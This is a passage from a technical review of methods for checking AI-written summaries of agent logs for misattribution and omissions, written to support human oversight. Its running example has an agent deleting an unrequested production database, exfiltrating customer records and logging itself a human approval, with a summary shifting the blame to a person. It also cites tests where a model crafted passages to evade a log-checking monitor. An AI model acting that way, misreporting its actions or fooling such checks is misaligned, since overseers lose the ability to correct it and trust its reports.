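One remedy is to compare triples of actor, action and object. Summary B contains "M. Osei, deleted, orders-prod-2", while the log has "deploy-7, deletes, orders-prod-2". In 2021, Nan and colleagues considered the tools for extracting such relations too inaccurate for practical use. A 2020 method called DAE checks whether the source supports each grammatical link in the summary. It also did badly on XSUM. Cao and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.04 between its scores and human judgements of factuality, compared with 0.16 for a simple measure of word overlap.

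Log fields often already give the actor, action and object, which makes the task easier because the program then has to extract triples only from the summary. It still has to work out that M. Osei is the subject of "copied" in Summary B and what "it" refers to in "deploy-7 approved it".

A simpler check is whether two entities that the summary connects also appear together in a log entry. Summary B connects ten pairs if the program treats M. Osei as the subject of "copied". Three of those pairs never appear in the same entry: M. Osei with orders-prod-2, with 4,180 and with ext-share-09. The program would flag all three, which are the most serious false accusations in the summary.

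The check would miss the others. M. Osei and orders-test-1 appear together in the entry where M. Osei asks for the deletion, so the claim that M. Osei carried it out would pass. The claim that deploy-7 approved the ticket would also pass, because deploy-7 opened the ticket and so shares an entry with it. The check would also wrongly flag the true sentence "M. Osei did not ask for orders-prod-2 to be deleted", since no entry contains both names. There seem to be no published detection rates for this method on agent logs.

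The most reliable approach is to have the summariser fill in a table as well as write prose. Each row would identify a log entry and give its actor, action and target, which a program would compare with the log. For the 02:16 deletion, Summary B's table would list M. Osei as the actor, while the log lists deploy-7. The program could also compare the order of the rows with the log's timestamps, and flag any row that lists an action as not done when the log records it. But the overseer reads the prose, which could still differ from the table, so a program can write the factual sentences from the checked rows using fixed templates.

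Yun and colleagues' results suggest that a program is better than a model at this kind of lookup. Their program, which used only exact matching and the table of labels, answered the question about citations correctly in all 64 cases and declined to answer whenever the evidence was insufficient. Given the table, the two models were right in 48 to 52 cases. However, the researchers made the answer key with the same matching rules, so the program's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The program also didn't have to interpret a summary's prose.

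Dai and colleagues tested a similar comparison on whole records of coding agents. They kept an independent ledger of the messages between the agent's software and the model, the processes the agent ran and the files it changed. A program then checked the ledger and the agent's own record for material missing from either one. In a test on 84 runs, it caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. Its search for material missing from the ledger is similar to source precision, which looks for names missing from the source. That search flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. A summary check would probably do worse, because a summary rephrases the log while these records mostly repeat the original wording.

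The researchers also gave a model the program's rules and asked it to add false passages that would go unnoticed. The original check caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence. Summary B similarly evades a check of names by putting genuine names in false roles. The researchers fixed their check by letting each ledger entry match only once, and the revised version caught all 50 attempts in the next round. That fix would not work for summaries, which may have good reason to mention the same event twice.

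Matching a summary to a field in the log shows what the log contains, but not whether it is true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often record their own approvals. In the example, deploy-7 opened the ticket that lists M. Osei as approver. An accurate summary of that ticket would pass every check described here, but to confirm the approval, the overseer would still have to ask M. Osei or find a record that deploy-7 could not have written.

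## Checking that required entities from the source reach the summary

Source precision cannot detect omissions. Summary A would score 1 if its ticket number were corrected, even though it doesn't mention the production database or the copied records. To find dropped entities, the program has to take entities from the log and look for them in the summary.

### Why plain recall fails

The simplest score is recall, the share of the source's entities that appear in the summary. The example log has 12 distinct entities, four of which are times. Summary A contains two of the 12, M. Osei and deploy-7, so its recall is 0.17. An overseer probably doesn't need the times, but a summary that left out only those would score just 0.67.

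This score is almost meaningless on a real log. If the log has 5,000 distinct entities and the summary has room for 20, recall cannot exceed 0.004. A summary with the 20 entities that matter most gets the same score as one with 20 process numbers. Aiming for high recall would also favour summaries that cram in as many values as possible.

The checking program should count only required entities, using a list drawn from a rubric or a set of fixed fields before anyone sees the summary.

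### Weighted recall

Some required entities matter more than others, so each gets a weight:

weighted recall = (total weight of the required entities in the summary) / (total weight of all required entities).

With equal weights, Summary A scores 1/7, or 0.14, because it contains only one of the seven required entities, M. Osei. If orders-prod-2 and ext-share-09 each weigh 3 and the other five weigh 1, the weights total 11 and Summary A scores 1/11, or 0.09.

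The weights make more difference when a summary lacks only one entity. With these weights, a summary without orders-test-1 scores 10/11 (0.91) and one without orders-prod-2 scores 8/11 (0.73). With equal weights, both would score 0.86, although only the loss of orders-prod-2 hides the violation. An organisation has to choose the weights by judgement, perhaps starting from the ranking of entity kinds.

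### Entities that must never be missing

When the list is long, a high score can hide a serious omission. Suppose the list has 50 entities, and orders-prod-2 has a weight of 3 while the other 49 have a weight of 1 each. A summary that lacks only orders-prod-2 scores 49/52, or 0.94, and passes a threshold of 0.9. It would fail only if the weight of orders-prod-2 were more than a ninth of the other entities' combined weight. That minimum is about 5.4 here and rises as the list grows.

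A simpler method is to mark some entities as mandatory and reject any summary that omits one, whatever its score. In agent logs, good candidates are targets that nobody authorised and recipients outside the organisation.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) apply a rule like this to the standing instructions that people write for AI agents. Their program, TypeCompact, shortens the instructions and then checks that every safety rule remains. It restores any missing rule, or labels the result "Unsafe" if there is no room. On a small group of instruction files with unusually many rules, it labelled 28% of the results unsafe and kept every rule in the rest. Without the check, shortened versions of the same files appeared to keep all their rules but had lost 57% of them on average.

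### When the name survives but the fact is lost

String matching is good at noticing a missing identifier, but finding the identifier proves much less. All the summary sentences in this table would pass:

| What is lost | In the log | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Action | deploy-7 deletes orders-prod-2 | deploy-7 accessed orders-prod-2 |
| Reason | deploy-7 cannot find orders-test-2, and deletes orders-prod-2 | Asked to delete orders-test-2, deploy-7 deleted orders-prod-2 |
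| Qualifier | deploy-7 lists M. Osei as approver in INC-5521 | M. Osei approved INC-5521 |

Conditions can disappear in the same way. If M. Osei had asked for the deletions "only after a backup", a summary could keep every name but drop those words.

Summarisers sometimes keep a required entity but drop important details about it. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a user told an assistant to "use type hints everywhere", and the summary recorded a preference for consistent code with type hints. A search of the summary for "type hints" would find a match even though "everywhere" is missing. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes how a summary could name a cancer drug and the family of proteins it acts on but omit the measurements of how well it works on each protein.

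Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how often a string test misses this kind of loss. Their test counts a rule as preserved if its key words survive. Two annotators checked a sample of 100 results and found that 28% of the rules the test had passed were weaker than the originals. In most of these cases, the program had cut the text to a tenth of its length and dropped a qualifier.

The string test overstated rule preservation more for some methods than for others. For a method that simply deleted parts of the instructions, the share of preserved rules was 71% by the string test but 41% by the annotators' judgement. For TypeCompact, which copies safety rules word for word, the shares were 91% and 86%.

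A slightly stricter program looks for an action word as well as the name, for instance by requiring some form of "delete" in the same sentence as orders-prod-2. It needs a list of synonyms to accept "removed" or "wiped", and a separate check for negation. Reasons and conditions vary too much in wording for this approach, so a model has to check whether the summary states each listed fact.

### COVERAGE-TRACE

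In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) test for a lost fact without searching the summary for it. They change the fact in the source and measure how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary.

In one example, a speaker at a meeting says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary repeats the fraction, and another says "a large share". If the transcript said "two thirds" instead, the summary with the fraction would fit it much worse, while the vague one would fit about as well.

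The calculation starts with the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. For a summary S with tokens s₁ to s_T and a source X, this is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all T tokens. The model doesn't write anything. It receives the source and the finished summary, and the program reads off the probability of each token in turn. If Xₖ is the source with the fact replaced by alternative k, the change is

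Δₖ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | Xₖ).

A large positive Δₖ suggests that the summary depends on the fact. The omission score is the average change over K alternatives with its sign reversed,

omission score = −(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K) / K,

so a higher score means the fact is more likely to be missing.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts with human-written summaries. In each pair, one summary covers a chosen fact, and the other is the same text with that fact removed or made vague. The facts were 24 reasons for decisions, 24 qualifications, 20 quantities, and 12 details of timing, cause or comparison. The probabilities came from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the ranges below cover all four.

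| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the fact's wording | 0.512 |
| Token recall (share of the fact's tokens found in the summary) | 0.609 |
| DeBERTa, a model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 0.640 |
| COVERAGE-TRACE, one alternative | 0.713–0.779 |
| COVERAGE-TRACE, up to three alternatives | 0.764–0.825 |
| One alternative, borrowed from a different example | 0.533–0.553 |
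| One alternative, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

When the alternatives came from other examples, the score fell close to chance, so the method responds to the chosen fact and not to just any edit of the source. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, with an AUROC of 0.731 to 0.787. Deletion would also remove the need to write plausible alternatives.

The paraphrase result is much less encouraging. When the researchers reworded each fact without changing its meaning, the summary's probability also shifted. Subtracting that shift lowered the AUROC for one alternative to about 0.6, roughly the same as token recall. The comparison is slightly uneven because four pairs had no usable paraphrase, but much of the method's apparent advantage seems to come from wording that the source and summary share. The researchers call the method a complementary signal and do not treat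 it as a measure of whether the meaning survived.

An automated audit found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, such as a replacement made inside a longer word. Excluding those pairs barely changed the results, which were then 0.749 to 0.821 with up to three alternatives.

The low score for exact matching is not evidence against using it on identifiers. The people who wrote the meeting summaries put facts in their own words, so searching for the source's wording would often miss facts that were there, but a summariser has no good reason to rephrase an identifier such as INC-5521.

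For logs, COVERAGE-TRACE would be most useful for catching what string matching misses, such as the reason deploy-7 deleted orders-prod-2, but this is where it did worst. With one alternative, it reached an AUROC of 0.888 on quantities but only 0.766 on qualifications and 0.719 on reasons, although each of these groups had 24 pairs or fewer. It would also probably pass Summary B, because changing orders-prod-2 in the log would make any summary containing that name less probable, even one that blamed the wrong party for the deletion.

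The method also takes a lot of computation on long logs. The model has to read the source once as written and once more for each alternative, so seven required facts with three alternatives each would take 22 readings. In the experiment, each source was an extract of at most 3,500 characters, far shorter than most agent logs. The operator also needs the probability of every token in a given text, which is easy to get from an open model but not available from every commercial one.

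### What coding agents lose when their context is summarised

An organisation could prevent most omissions by having a program copy the required entities directly from the log into the summary. The best evidence for doing this comes from summaries that replace a coding agent's history.

Salle and colleagues found that in real coding sessions, a single summary lost 19% of users' instructions, but more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to work out much of what it was building, but a prohibition the user typed into the chat may not be recorded anywhere else.

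Summaries also easily lose exact values. Subramani (2026) describes in *LANTERN* how summaries replace port numbers with "configured the database" and error codes with "fixed a bug". Subramani tested 94 long conversations, fewer than half of them about coding, and estimates that a single summary loses more than half of a conversation's specific facts.

Telling the summariser to keep important details doesn't guarantee that it will. Salle and colleagues' prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but on the programming test with three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 rules per summary. GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5, so the choice of model matters a lot. Each new summary builds on the last, so later summaries cannot recover a dropped rule.

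Zerhoudi and colleagues told four models to shorten instruction files and "keep every safety rule and procedural command verbatim". The models kept only 45% to 53% of the safety rules when they halved the text. After five rounds, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had kept 10%. Some of this loss may come from the scoring, because the researchers cut off any output over the length limit.

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked specifically for the user's instructions. On long chats, the resulting summaries kept fewer than 40% of them, far fewer than their separate list did. A list is also better because later summaries do not rewrite it.

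### Copying required entities verbatim

Several coding agents already preserve some material without relying on the summary to include it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that Claude Code reloads its system prompt and the project's main instruction file from disk. Rules that apply only to certain folders disappear until the agent next accesses a matching file. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that Mistral Vibe places the user's earlier messages alongside the summary. When messages refer to files, the system in *LCM* (2026) attaches the files' identifiers to every summary of those messages.

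Checking the finished summary is less common. Gemini CLI is the only coding agent examined in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) that checks its own summary. It asks the model whether anything critical is missing. The software company Factory tests shortened histories by asking questions, such as which files the agent changed, and has a model grade the answers from 0 to 5. A score of 3 allows "minor issues", which might include omitting a file that an overseer needs to know about.

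Copying everything would defeat the purpose of a summary. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses one of four treatments for each field in an agent's history: keep the exact value, replace it with a pointer to the stored original, summarise it, or leave it out. If later steps need different treatments, the program chooses one that satisfies them all, and it keeps the exact value when it can't determine whether a later step needs it. These choices depend on what the agent needs to continue, so a version for oversight would have to use what could change the overseer's decision instead. It might keep an identifier such as orders-prod-2 exactly, replace a long command output with a pointer to its log line, and omit process numbers.

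Copying the whole log entry is usually better than copying just the name. The 02:16 entry in the example is only one sentence, and it includes the actor, both deletions and the reason for the substitution. The program should leave out passwords and keys, and mark the copied text as evidence so that an AI monitor doesn't follow any instructions in it.

A program should copy the required entities into the summary, because even a model designed for the task can alter them. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens coding histories while copying identifiers, paths and error messages. In its output, 96.0% of the identifiers, dotted paths and numbers were also in the input. The other 4% may include harmless reformatting, but an overseer can't tell which values to trust.

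Copying listed entities exactly into a summary does not protect any that the list omits. TypeCompact kept every safety rule when halving the text and 80% when cutting it to a tenth, but those figures count only the rules its classifier had recognised. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule written as a command but only 62% of those written as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". The rate for facts rose to 90% when the model judged whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe, a question close to the decision test for required entities. A model could just as easily overlook a statement in a log that a database is in production.

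Searching an archive after summarising is a weaker substitute for checking the summary against a list of required entities, because the search depends on predicting what is relevant. Subramani's system stores every turn of a conversation and retrieves the passages that seem relevant, which made 76% of the specific facts available again. In a breakdown by type, it missed 420 facts, and 361 of those were never in the passages it considered.

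If a program copies every required entity into the summary, weighted recall is always 1. The score should therefore cover only the prose, since some overseers will read that and skip the copied entries. Readers can also disregard information they have been given. In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, the agent made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user repeated the instruction after the summary.

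*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists ways the copying can fail. If a user approves something by clicking a button, the software may store the click as a tool result, and a program that copies only typed messages will lose the approval. One huge pasted message can use up all the space reserved for the user's words. The list of changed files can also come back empty after a restart.

Joshi tests for such failures by running a deliberately bad summariser three times in a row and checking after each pass that the rules, the user's messages and the recorded facts are intact. An oversight team could run the same test with a summariser that returns a blank page, and check that all seven required entities from the example log still reach the overseer.

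## How model-based judges check faithfulness

A summary can contain every required entity and still be false, as Summary B is. Catching such errors requires comparing the meaning of the summary with that of its source, which model-based judges are meant to do.

Almost every model-based judge checks whether an ordinary reader would agree that a claim in the summary is true according to the source. A claim fails if the source contradicts it or doesn't support it, so this test covers both invented and misattributed entities.

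### Entailment classifiers

The oldest design uses a task called natural language inference, in which a classifier receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the hypothesis is to follow from the premise. To check a summary, the program uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), researchers first tried this in 2019 and found that the standard training data for the task transferred poorly to summaries.

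Part of the problem was length, because the classifiers had learned from much shorter texts than a news article. SummaC, a method from 2022, therefore works at the level of sentences. A simple version of this idea scores a summary sentence s by the source sentence d that supports it best:

support(s) = max over all d of P(s follows from d).

In the invented log, "deploy-7 copied 4,180 customer records to ext-share-09" should score highly against the 02:19 entry. The same sentence with M. Osei as the subject should score low against all four entries. But "deploy-7 deleted a production database and then copied customer records" would also score low, even though it is true, because no single entry supports all of it.

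The choice of classifier matters a great deal. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested several checks on 120 AI-written highlights of hotels, each a sentence or so drawn from a longer description. About 20 people judged whether each highlight contained an error. An older classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.08 with these judgements, and a newer one, trained on more data, reached 0.67. Counting the words that the highlight shared with the description reached 0.63. Counting shared words would not help with Summary B, though, because it takes most of its words from the log.

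### Trained checkers

Later researchers trained models specifically to check claims against documents. AlignScore, which has 355 million parameters, was trained on 4.7 million examples covering seven language tasks. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck roughly matched GPT-4o after training on only 35,000 examples, which a much larger model had written.

Both give a verdict without a reason. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter checker that also explains its verdict:

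1. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 read pairs of documents and claims and write its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each.
2. They discarded examples with the wrong verdict, examples whose explanation did not make a small Llama model more confident of the right answer, and examples that did not help that model with at least half of a varied set of other cases. They then trained the Llama model on the rest.
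3. They continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model earned one point for the right verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained copy of the Llama model to the right verdict.

The table gives average scores on 12 sets of claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
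|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | Not reported |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | Not reported |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is negligible, and GPT-5.2 did better on the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN (87.9 against 84.9). Their costs differ about 150-fold. FaithLens's explanations could help an overseer find the relevant log line faster, but they are not proof. The third reward tests whether an explanation leads a weaker model to the right verdict, and a confident explanation with a wrong reason could sometimes do that.

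In 2026, several companies released decision models, which choose among fixed answers and give a probability for each instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that such models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of eleven datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports each claim. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound claims that the checker passes, so guessing scores 50%. The best decision model scored 79.45%. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines three models' answers and scored 79.51%, effectively a tie. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmark and a different measure, so their scores are not comparable with these.

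Averaged over the eleven datasets, GauntletScore caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18.1% of supported ones. It caught a smaller share of the unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN (33 of 57), and one of its component models, used alone, caught 21.

### Verifying one claim at a time

A judge that rates a long summary as a whole can easily pass it despite one wrong detail, because most of it is right. Claim-by-claim verification avoids this by splitting the summary into statements, checking each against the source, and passing the summary only if every statement passes.

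Hobbs and Hinson's results suggest that checking a summary in smaller pieces helps when the summary is longer. GauntletScore was right on 15 AggreFact-CNN summaries that the component model got wrong, and in eight of these the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. Most of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were single wrong details, such as a wrong time or quantity, or two sides swapped. When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split claims into smaller facts, no checker's average score changed by more than 0.5 points, probably because most claims in their test were already short.

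Summary B has only one sentence, but it makes five claims that a judge should reject:

| Claim in Summary B | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| M. Osei deleted orders-test-1 | Osei asked for the deletion; deploy-7 carried it out |
| M. Osei could not find orders-test-2 | deploy-7 could not find it |
| M. Osei deleted orders-prod-2 | deploy-7 deleted it, and nobody had asked for that |
| M. Osei copied 4,180 records to ext-share-09 | deploy-7 copied them |
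| deploy-7 approved it in INC-5521 | deploy-7 opened the ticket and listed Osei as approver |

All of these rows pass entity matching, and the first, second and last would also pass a check of which entities share a log entry. A model-based judge can distinguish requesting an action from performing it, and opening a ticket from approving one. A lenient judge might accept the first row because Osei ordered the deletion, so its instructions should state that requesting an action doesn't count as performing it.

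As with extracting triples, the model that splits the summary has to work out who did each action and what "it" refers to. If the model guesses, the judge may check a claim the summary never made.

### Prompted judges

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge without special training. The operator gives it the source, the summary, a definition of the errors to look for and a format for the answer. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used a typical prompt on news summaries. It told the judge to give its reason first and then quote the exact words in the summary that the article doesn't support, or answer "none". The quoted words show the overseer where to look, and a program can confirm that they appear in the summary. This check is useful because judges sometimes misdescribe the text they are rating or make up flaws, according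 to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026).

Different models flag very different numbers of errors. In a second part of the hotel study, two sets of paid annotators checked 496 highlights and marked 320 and 315 errors. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 178. o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. GPT-4o probably overmarked by more than these counts suggest, because experts who reviewed a sample of the annotators' marks found that slightly over half were not errors.

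Newer models also differ in this way. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, with several decision models. One test used 2,675 AI-written answers, summaries and descriptions, each with its source. The three judges in the table had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost of 1,000 checks |
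|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | $4.10 |
| jev (TypeSafe) | 79.4% | 14.4% | $0.08 |
| pplx (Perplexity) | 68.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 |

An overseer would use these three judges differently. Hobbs and Hinson report that Vectara, which tracks how often models add unsupported content to summaries, measured rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026 for the newest models of four leading developers. Suppose 10% of 2,000 summaries are flawed, a rate within that range. At the rates in the table, gpt-6-sol would flag 188 of the 200 flawed summaries and 518 sound ones, while pplx would flag 137 flawed summaries and 58 sound ones. If the team can reread hundreds of logs, gpt-6-sol is the better choice. Otherwise, pplx is more suitable.

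Adjusting the threshold would do little to improve gpt-6-sol's verdicts. Across all the kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of the wrong ones.

Small changes to a judge's prompt can have surprising effects. When Schmidtová and colleagues changed their prompt to call for more leniency and added an example of a correct highlight, the judges flagged more errors. An organisation that rewords its judge's prompt should therefore measure both error rates again.

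### Who said what

The closest test of an error like Summary B's is *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Two trained annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. The errors arose naturally, and 70.3% of the summaries had at least one that counted as a hallucination.

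Four models then judged every summary sentence for one kind of error at a time, using a definition and examples of that error. The table gives the balanced accuracy per summary for three of the models.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% | 58.7% |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% | 54.4% |
| Real details wrongly linked | 68.8% | 54.1% | 57.5% |
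| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 47.8% |
| Invented conversation | 62.8% | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| A speaker's statement given as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

The two stronger models were well above chance at noticing a wrong speaker, but a balanced accuracy of 71% could mean that a judge misses 29% of the errors and wrongly flags 29% of the sound summaries. Both models were barely better than chance at noticing changed meanings. The researchers suspect the judges tolerated more rewording than the annotators, who applied a fairly strict standard.

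The last row matters for logs because agents often record their own approvals, and a summary may then report those approvals as fact. GPT-5 was good at finding this kind of error, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not much better than chance.

Misattribution may be easier to detect in a log than in these conversations because most log entries name the actor, but the conversations were short and had only two speakers. All four judges date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may do better.

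Ramnath and colleagues also tried asking judges to find hallucinations in general, using four definitions of the term. Replacing a plain definition with a more detailed one from earlier research lowered Llama 3.1 70B's balanced accuracy from 64.4% to 57.4%, but raised Claude's by about one point. Three of the four judges did best with a prompt that listed the researchers' own error types, including the wrong speaker. For summaries of logs, this suggests using a prompt that names the errors that matter, such as a wrong actor or a false approval, instead of asking only whether the summary is accurate.

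### Why human labels are an uncertain yardstick

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which are often wrong themselves. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, argue that people tend to pass a summary when most of it is right. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If sᵢ is 1 when the source supports sentence i and 0 when it doesn't, the label for a summary of n sentences should be

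min(s₁, …, sₙ).

A summary with one false sentence out of three should get 0. But its average,

(s₁ + … + sₙ) / n,

is 0.67, and somebody who goes by an overall impression may pass it.

Most benchmarks have only one label per summary. So the researchers had five open models judge every sentence, and compared the human labels with both the minimum and the average of each model's verdicts on a summary's sentences. The average correlated better with the human labels for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two.

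The judges' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely moves the average. To check for this, an annotator labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand. Depending on the benchmark, the best judge, Qwen3-32B, was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, on 16% to 29%. The researchers calculated that the comparison on AggreFact-CNN is valid only if a judge's error rate is below 17.5%. All five estimates are below that, but the sample was so small that every 95% confidence interval extends above it. HaluEval, one of the two benchmarks with the clearest pattern, is doubtful for a different reason. Its "faithful" summaries are the original reference summaries, so errors in them may be better evidence of mistakes by the writers than of leniency by the raters.

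The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues collected summaries that the benchmarks label faithful but in which all five judges flagged the same sentence. They reviewed 78 such sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. In a follow-up on labels for single sentences, one sentence labeled faithful cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386. This is the same kind of mistake as writing INC-5512 for INC-5521, and a judge that correctly flagged it would have been marked wrong on the benchmark.

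Atasoy and colleagues found similar problems in two sets of news summaries. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 1,835 summaries, and two of the researchers reviewed 141 cases in which at least one model disagreed with the original label. Both models disagreed with the label in 84 of these cases, and the reviewers sided with the models in 70 of them. On the smaller set, which they reviewed in full, the new labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

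This probably overstates how often the models were right. The reviewers saw the models' reasons but none for the original labels, which made the models' case more persuasive. They also looked only at disagreements, so any error that both the models and the original annotators had missed stayed in the data.

If developers tune a judge to match such labels, it may learn to overlook a single wrong detail, such as the name of a deleted database in a log summary. An organisation can test a judge more reliably by planting errors in summaries of its own logs, because it then knows exactly what is wrong.

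Under the strict rule, an unreliable judge can wrongly flag many summaries, because false alarms add up over sentences just as they do over entities. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of accurate sentences, independently of each other, it would flag 65% of error-free ten-sentence summaries.

### Long logs, cost and repeatability

Judges do somewhat worse with long sources. Hobbs and Hinson found that GauntletScore's balanced accuracy fell from 81.0% on documents under 200 words to 77.4% on those of 800 words or more. Two of its component models, used alone, fell from about 80% to between 74% and 75%. Agent logs are far longer than 800 words, and nothing in these results suggests that accuracy would stop falling at that length.

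One remedy is to have the summariser cite log entries and let the judge read only those. The judge can then refute "M. Osei deleted orders-prod-2" if the summary cites the 02:16 entry. It can't verify a claim such as "no customer data left the company" this way, because any entry in the log could contradict it. The judge also needs nearby entries when the cited one depends on them, for instance to learn whether a user had already withdrawn an approval.

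Reading the whole log for every claim gets expensive. To check a summary with ten claims against a 30,000-token log, the judge would have to read about 300,000 tokens. At the prices Liu and colleagues used, this would cost about $0.60 with gpt-6-sol and $0.006 with pplx, provided the model accepts inputs as long as the log. Checking all ten claims in one reading would cut the cost to about a tenth, but would lose some of the benefit of considering each claim separately.

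Speed matters too if an AI monitor has to act on the summary. In the test with sources, gpt-6-sol took two seconds per check and pplx about a third of a second. Liu and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which pplx passes the cases where its confidence is lowest to another decision model. The cascade's balanced accuracy was 84.6%, about two points above gpt-6-sol's, at a few per cent of the cost. They chose how many cases to pass on using the same data they tested it on, but a version that avoided this scored at most about half a point lower.

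A prompted judge can give different verdicts on the same summary, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this variation by always taking the most probable output. Ramnath and colleagues ran their three non-OpenAI judges five times and combined the answers. Repetition reduces random variation, but it cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question about short financial texts with easily confused names. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Those models were answering questions, not judging summaries, but the result suggests that five identical verdicts should not count as five pieces of evidence.

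Verdicts can also change over months because the provider of a hosted model may update or retire it. An organisation that runs its own trained checker can keep the same version as long as it needs to and rerun old checks if somebody disputes a decision.

### Errors that judge and summariser share

A judge is least useful when it misses the summariser's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* explains that this is likely when both come from the same model family, because they have probably learned from similar data and have similar gaps in their knowledge. If both misread an unusual command as harmless, the judge will confirm the summariser's mistake.

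Judges may also prefer text from models in their own family, but the evidence is mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for this preference among judges rating answers from three models and, after controlling for answer quality, found no significant effect for any family. Even a judge without this preference could miss the same things as other models in its family, so the result doesn't settle the matter for oversight.

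Choosing a judge from another developer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested models on grading work against written criteria, found that errors were correlated across developers and even between decision models and ordinary language models. The language models repeated nearly all of the errors that a decision model made confidently. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that a decision model and a leading language model were equally accurate at checking claims against documents but made different errors.

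The shared background can also be hard to see, because a small checker may have learned from examples that a larger model wrote or filtered. *ThinknCheck* (2026), a checker with a billion parameters, was trained only on examples where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label, which excluded about 21% of the original set. Some of the excluded labels were no doubt wrong, but in other cases GPT-4o-mini must have been wrong, and the checker could not learn from those. So before relying on a judge, an organisation should find out which models wrote or filtered the judge's training data, and test the judge on errors that the organisation's own summariser has made.

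## Why judges miss omissions, and what helps

A judge that checks faithfulness takes claims from the summary and looks for support in the source, so an omission gives it nothing to check. In two separate sets of experiments on medical texts, judges did little better than chance even when asked directly whether the summary left out anything important.

### Removed lines in AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on a very simple version of the task. Each model was given a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, and the two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens. A short program comparing the versions line by line would get every answer right.

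The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 0.712. GPT-4.1 scored 0.493, and no model scored above 0.400 on the code changes. The researchers also inserted lines and had three of the models look for them. These models scored nearly 0.995 on inserted lines in poems and at least 0.862 in code. On removed lines, they scored 0.302 to 0.735 in poems and 0.290 to 0.357 in code. The comparison slightly favours insertions, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would look out of place in a code change.

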